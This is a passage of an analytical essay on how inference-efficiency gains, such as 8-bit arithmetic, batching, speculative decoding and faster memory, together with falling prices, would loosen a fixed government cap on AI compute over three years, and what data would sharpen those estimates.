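In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all together, as if reading a prompt. The large model accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p ÷ q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models gave it. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token and discards the rest of the draft. Erdil notes that the resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

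The method uses idle arithmetic units to save readings of the large model. If the small model drafts γ tokens at a time and each has a probability α of acceptance, one check yields (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens on average. With F operations per token for the large model and f for the small one,

operations per token = γ(F + f)(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α^γ)

If Llama 3 8B drafts four tokens at a time for Llama 3 70B to check, with Erdil's acceptance rate of 80%, each check yields about three tokens. Each token then takes 211 billion operations instead of 140 billion, about 50% more. Erdil calls the extra arithmetic negligible when the small model needs little enough compute, but he leaves out the tokens that the large model checks and rejects.

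Speculative decoding speeds up a model less as batches grow and the idle capacity disappears. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the method on H100s with widely used serving software. On school mathematics questions, a version called EAGLE ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1.73 times its ordinary speed with one request at a time and 1.21 times with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a steeper drop for a coding agent, from more than 2.5 times ordinary speed at a batch size of one to below ordinary speed at maximum batch sizes above 32.

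Mixture-of-experts models may keep more of the benefit. According to *SPEED-Bench* (2026), arithmetic seldom limits them, because each token uses only a few experts. But *LIMINAL* finds that arithmetic limits DeepSeek-V3 when batches are very large and texts are short, so the benefit has limits for these models too.

Some newer methods do even more arithmetic to gain speed. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), the small model prepares drafts for many possible results of the check while the check is still running. With four drafted tokens and two guesses at each point, it drafts ten times as many tokens, most of which the system throws away.

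When speculative decoding makes chips more productive, it lets an operator generate more text under a capacity rule. Under the other two rules, it uses more of the cap to generate the same text, so an operator at the limit would turn it off unless speed mattered more than total output.

#### Faster memory

Faster memory shortens the wait between calculations without changing them. The gain is smaller than the memory bottleneck alone would suggest, because communication between chips takes up much of the remaining time. In Erdil's simplified model of many chips, the shortest possible time per token varies with the cube root of memory time, so doubling memory speed cuts the time per token by about 20%. He checks this against Groq's chips, whose memory is about 24 times as fast as an H100's. They were only two to three times as fast per user as the best service on Nvidia chips, roughly in line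 with the cube root of 24, which is 2.9.

Tests on single chips also show a limit to the gains from faster memory. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 took about 17 milliseconds per token to run Qwen-2.5-7B for one user. Reading 7 billion 16-bit parameters at the chip's full memory speed should take about 4 milliseconds. By that estimate, doubling the memory speed would save about 2 milliseconds per token and make the chip at most 1.15 times as fast. The H100 used a smaller share of its memory speed than any other chip in the study, and the much cheaper L4 could do the same work at a lower cost per token.

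Memory speed matters more for long texts, where the chip has to read a large store of keys and values for every user.

#### The effects compared

| Technique | Size of the effect | Operations rule | Capacity rule | Precision-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 1.3 to 1.7 times as many tokens per H100 | No change | Loosens 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold | Loosens 2-fold |
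| Larger batches | Cost per token up to 36 times lower on an H100 | No change | Loosens up to 36-fold from near idle | No change |
| Separate machines for reading and writing | 1.4 times less chip time in the invented example | No change | Loosens 1.4-fold in the example | No change |
| Speculative decoding | 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast for Llama 3.1 8B | Tightens, with about a third fewer tokens in the Llama 3 70B example | Loosens 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold, but can tighten at large batch sizes | Tightens as under the operations rule |
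| Memory twice as fast | At most 1.15 times as fast for one user of an H100 | No change | Loosens at most 1.15-fold | No change |

Multiplying the factors in the capacity column together overstates their combined gain, because batching, speculative decoding and faster memory all use the same idle arithmetic units. A host that has adopted one gains less from the others.

### How far these savings can go

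Byrnes's limits on optimisation apply to these savings, and chips cannot reach 100% utilisation in practice. Erdil assumes that heat and other constraints hold a chip to about 70% of its rated speed, so Llama 3 70B, running at 11% of peak, has room for a 6-fold improvement. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could raise the total to about 25-fold if it made the chips four times as fast. Going to one bit would add another factor of 4 at most, if models still worked.

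If operations per task fell threefold a year, they would pass the 25-fold mark in three years. Every task must need some minimum number of operations, but nobody knows what it is. Developers can keep looking for smaller models, shorter reasoning and forms of attention that need fewer operations, whereas a host cannot raise utilisation any further once its chips are full. A capacity rule would therefore loosen faster than an operations rule while hosts were still improving utilisation, then at about the same rate.

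### What an "algorithmic" remainder measures

Gundlach and colleagues' remainder combines the two kinds of saving because their chip trend leaves out utilisation. If markups stay the same, the remainder is the fall in F ÷ u, the peak capacity each task occupies, which is what a capacity rule counts. The remainder is therefore a better guide to a capacity rule than to an operations rule.

For example, hosts might have switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers during the year, which let each chip serve 1.7 times as many tokens, and adopted speculative decoding, which added another factor of 1.2. Better models would then account for only a factor of 1.6 in the remainder of 3.2 for GPQA Diamond. The capacity rule would loosen 3.2-fold. If the operator did not use speculative decoding, the precision-weighted rule would loosen 3.1-fold and the operations rule 1.6-fold. If the operator did use it and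 it added 50% to the operations, the operations rule would hardly loosen.

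## How fast a fixed cap loosens under each view

Suppose a government sets Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and leaves it unchanged for three years. A capped system can do more work at the end of that time only if each task needs fewer operations. To estimate that saving from a price trend, we divide the annual factor P by everything else that lowers prices:

annual loosening = P ÷ (h × m × u)

Here h is the growth in computing per dollar, m is the fall in markups and u is the rise in utilisation, each as an annual factor. Cubing the result gives how much the cap loosens over three years.

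The table uses 1.4 for h. The last row starts from Gundlach and colleagues' figure for all frontier models on GPQA Diamond and removes markups as well as hardware. The other studies don't estimate markups, so their remainders still include them. All four remainders include any rise in utilisation.

| Price trend | Annual factor | Remainder | Three years of the price trend | Three years of the remainder |
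|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13 | 9.3 | 2,200 | 800 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.4 | 2.4 | 39 | 14 |
| Zhu | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3 | 3.2 | 150 | 33 |

After three years, a capped system would do 33 times as much work by Gundlach and colleagues' remainder, and 1.7 times as much by Zhu's. Mistaking the factor of 13 for the loosening rate would give 2,200 times as much.

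To keep the permitted amount of work constant, an agency would have to lower the cap by the same factor as the fall in operations per task. The new cap would be 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s after a 33-fold fall, or 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s after a 1.7-fold fall. If the agency planned for a 2,200-fold fall and the true figure was 33, it would cut the permitted work to about a sixty-seventh of what it intended.

Cubing the annual figures to cover three years also magnifies the statistical uncertainty. The 90% interval for the annual remainder of 3.2 becomes 4 to 310. The 95% interval for Zhu's index becomes 0.5 to 5.3, where a figure below 1 means that tasks needed more operations than before. Zhu's estimates vary with how the data are treated, and at the lowest, a fall of 0.34 a year in logs, cheaper chips account for the whole price decline.

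The factor of 13 is also an average over scores of different ages. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a score that has been available for two years falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. If that rate held for three years, the cap would loosen 38-fold after dividing out hardware's contribution. For a brand-new score, whose price falls faster at first, it would loosen about 600-fold. Both figures still include the effects of markups and utilisation, and early price premiums would inflate the 600-fold figure more.

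### Why one study's remainder doesn't fit another's total

The two best-known results differ in data and method, so combining them does not reliably show how much of the price decline comes from fewer operations. Doing so would give 45%, because the logarithm of 3.2 is 45% of the logarithm of 13. The 13 comes from five benchmarks since 2023, while the 3.2 comes from open-weight models on one benchmark between April 2024 and late 2025. Roodman and Bye also search for the cheapest reasoning setting and token budget, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use the settings that Epoch AI happened to test.

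The combined figures also imply implausibly high starting markups. Dividing 13 by 1.4 and then by 3.2 leaves a factor of 2.9 a year, or 24 over three years, to attribute to falling markups. Sellers who ended up selling at cost would have had to start with a gross margin of 96%.

Gundlach and colleagues had a similar problem comparing their rates with Epoch AI's earlier and much higher ones. They attribute the gap to their counting tokens, having far more models per benchmark, and starting in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase. Tadepalli acknowledges a mismatch in his own work, which divides an efficiency trend that starts in April 2024 by a staffing trend that starts in late 2022.

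Company accounts are safer to use for estimating how far markups could change the result. The highest markup they suggest is 6.7. If markups had fallen from 6.7 to 1 over the three years, the 800-fold remainder would shrink to 120-fold, or 4.9-fold a year. If hosts had also made the whole 6-fold gain in utilisation that Erdil's figures allow, it would shrink to 20-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. Both assumptions are extreme, so it would be hard to reduce Roodman and Bye's trend to a rate near 1.2 a year without also supposing that the benchmark scores are misleading.

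Markups may instead have risen. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, from the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to 70% in a year. That would have raised its markup from 1.6 to 3.3 times cost, so its costs would have fallen by about twice the factor that its prices did. If markups on a fixed ability had risen as much across the market, the remainder would rise from 9.3 to 19. A company's average margin is weak evidence for that, because it includes premiums on new models.

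Direct counts of operations avoid these problems. Going from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cut operations by a factor of 2.3 a year, or 12 over three years. Going from DeepSeek's V3.2 to V4-Flash cut them by a factor of between 2.0 and 4.0 a year, or 8 to 64 over three years. Both pairs are consistent with the remainders of 2.4 and 3.2. By comparison, 1.2 looks too low for an operator who can choose the most efficient model, which makes sense because Zhu's index averages over models that such an operator would ignore.

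The pairs don't rule out a rate as high as 9.3. The first pair compares an old model with a much better one, and both pairs hold the number of tokens per answer constant, so neither includes savings from shorter reasoning. The Densing Law's factor of 10.8 a year would loosen the cap 1,300-fold, though that rate is probably too high.

### If the cap counts capacity

A rise in utilisation loosens a capacity rule, so for that rule we divide the price trend only by h and m, and the remainders in the table need no further correction. For an operations rule, we also have to divide by u, which nobody has measured across the market. The next table shows the three-year loosening for two possible rises in utilisation.

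| Annual remainder | Capacity rule | Operations rule, utilisation doubles | Operations rule, utilisation rises 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 800 | 400 | 130 |
| 3.2 | 33 | 16 | 5.5 |
| 2.4 | 14 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If utilisation rose 6-fold and Zhu's remainder were right, tasks would need more than three times as many operations as before. The direct counts suggest that tasks need fewer, so those two assumptions probably can't both be true for the models a capped operator would use.

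The right value of h also depends on whether the rule limits capacity or operations. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, better memory and communication between chips let each unit of computing capacity support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This improvement would loosen a capacity rule, because a regulator who counts only peak arithmetic would miss it, but it would not loosen an operations rule.

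We should therefore divide the price trend by the improvement in peak arithmetic per dollar, which is 1.49 in Epoch AI's newer series, for a capacity rule, and by 1.49 × 1.8 for an operations rule. At Gundlach and colleagues' open-weight trend of 4.6-fold a year, a fixed cap would loosen about 30-fold over three years under the capacity rule and 5-fold under the operations rule. This assumes that one year's gain in agent capacity also applies to exam questions and would continue for three years.

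### More copies of the same system

All these rates describe a system of fixed ability. Its operator can use the saving to run more copies, run each copy faster, or both.

If the original GPT-4 took 560 billion operations per token, a system at the cap could run about 25 million streams of text at human pace. A 33-fold loosening would raise that to about 840 million streams of the same quality, and a 1.7-fold loosening would raise it to 43 million.

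Running a model faster uses up the cap just as running more copies does. In July 2026, OpenAI began selling a faster version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at twice the standard price, with up to 2.5 times lower latency and "no change in intelligence", according to Latent Space (2026). If the faster version uses the same number of operations per token and writes 2.5 times as fast, each stream uses 2.5 times as much of the cap while it runs, and the total number of tasks finished per second under the cap stays the same. Lower operation counts don't guarantee that a single copy can run faster, since memory and communication between chips may still limit its speed.

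The cap also applies to each system separately. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, buyers would get about 16 times as much each quarter after three years, enough to run many more systems at the limit. Better chips can therefore increase the world's total AI work without loosening the cap on any one system.

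Benchmark answers are only part of most jobs. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, argued that finished work also takes retries, checks and human approval, and that its cost probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Aguirre's definition would count a model that checks another model's answers. If checking takes 20% of a job's operations and doesn't get more efficient, a 33-fold saving on the other 80% would let a capped system finish only 4.5 times as many jobs. If checking improved as quickly as answering, the system could finish 33 times as many.

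More copies of a system may also be a poor substitute for a better one. Tadepalli points out that standard models of research treat enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher, which he finds implausible. In his own model, AI can do only some research tasks, people do the rest, and the two kinds of task are complements.

In Tadepalli's equations, if AI can do half the tasks and at first supplies as much labour as the human staff, 33 times as much AI labour would raise research output by a factor of 2.5, and 2,200 times as much would raise it by a factor of 2.9. Even unlimited AI labour would only triple it, because the human tasks would limit output. These figures use his baseline setting for how well tasks substitute for each other, which comes from other models of economic growth. Tadepalli says nobody has estimated it for AI research. But if he is roughly right, the difference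 between a 33-fold and a 2,200-fold loosening matters much less than it seems, as long as the system's abilities stay the same.

The same chips can run more agents or more capable ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on the most advanced models. With cheap models, the upper limit is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Both estimates are based on memory, but a cap on operations would create a similar tradeoff.

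### Greater ability under the same cap

A fixed-capability price trend measures how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. To know what new abilities would fit under the cap, we also need to know how many more operations a better result takes. If the saving is 3.2-fold a year, a result that takes 10 times as many operations would become as cheap as the old result is now in two years, and one that takes 1,000 times as many would take six years.

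Gundlach and colleagues' regressions allow a rough estimate of how fast a fixed cap loosens on GPQA Diamond. Among models on their price-performance frontier, spending ten times as much on the test is associated with a rise in score from 50% to 64%. At constant spending, a score of 50% rises to 66% in a year. Some of that rise comes from cheaper chips and thinner margins, which buy more operations for the same money. Without those effects, a system limited to the same number of operations would go from 50% to about 84% in three years. With no limit on spending, the trend reaches 98%. Extending 19 months of data this far is risky, but the estimate suggests that a fixed cap would slow the growth of ability without stopping it.

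The cost of setting a record, by contrast, has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI. At $2 an hour, $3,000 rents 1,500 hours of H100 time, enough for at most 5 × 10²¹ operations. A system at the cap could perform that many in just under a minute.

If the number of operations used to set a record kept growing by the estimated factor of 4 to 25 a year, the same system would need between an hour and ten days for one attempt at a record-setting task three years later. The cap would then restrict record performance more than it did at the start, even though older levels of performance would have become easier to reach under it.

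According to Wing's article, the price of flagship models fell from $30 to $1.25, then rose to about $5 with GPT-5.5.

Some abilities have no earlier price. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, including many of the tasks in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Price trends for older abilities could not have predicted when these new ones would arrive.

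Whether an operator prefers more copies or greater ability depends on the work. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of programming tokens on OpenRouter halves in about nine weeks, as customers move to newer models. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline. The rates for fixed ability are therefore probably a good guide to what a loosening cap would allow in translation. In programming, customers soon stop wanting the level of ability whose price has fallen.

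### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number is the count of operations per request, reported with the model's score. Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish the resources used for each benchmark result as well as its price. A developer could report the total operations for a whole test, including discarded drafts, failed attempts and checks by other models. Comparing the totals for old and new models at the same score would directly measure how much a fixed cap on operations loosens. Developers may resist because dividing the total by the number of tokens reveals roughly how many active parameters a model has, but they could report the total to a regulator in confidence.

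Knowing utilisation would make it possible to convert between the two counting rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. If those developers published how many tokens each of their models processed, outsiders could work out the peak capacity used per token, which is what a capacity rule counts. They would still need the operations per token to tell whether a change came from busier chips or a more efficient model.

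Repeated tests could separate hardware gains from software gains. According to *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark of serving speed on different chips, and its AgentX test imitates a long session with a coding agent. Running the same model on the same chip every few months would show how much serving software had improved. Running it on new chips with the same software would show how much hardware had contributed. These tests measure what a host could achieve, so the results need comparing with the utilisation that hosts report.

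Readers could calculate how much of a price cut came from a lower markup if developers published the cost of serving each model, old and new, separately from the costs of training and free users.

Zhu's index of cost per task is largely inconclusive, partly because it had no monthly token counts. Evaluators could fill this gap cheaply by rerunning a fixed set of tasks each month and recording the token counts, prices and reasoning settings. Later researchers could then tell whether newer models used fewer tokens or just cost less per token.
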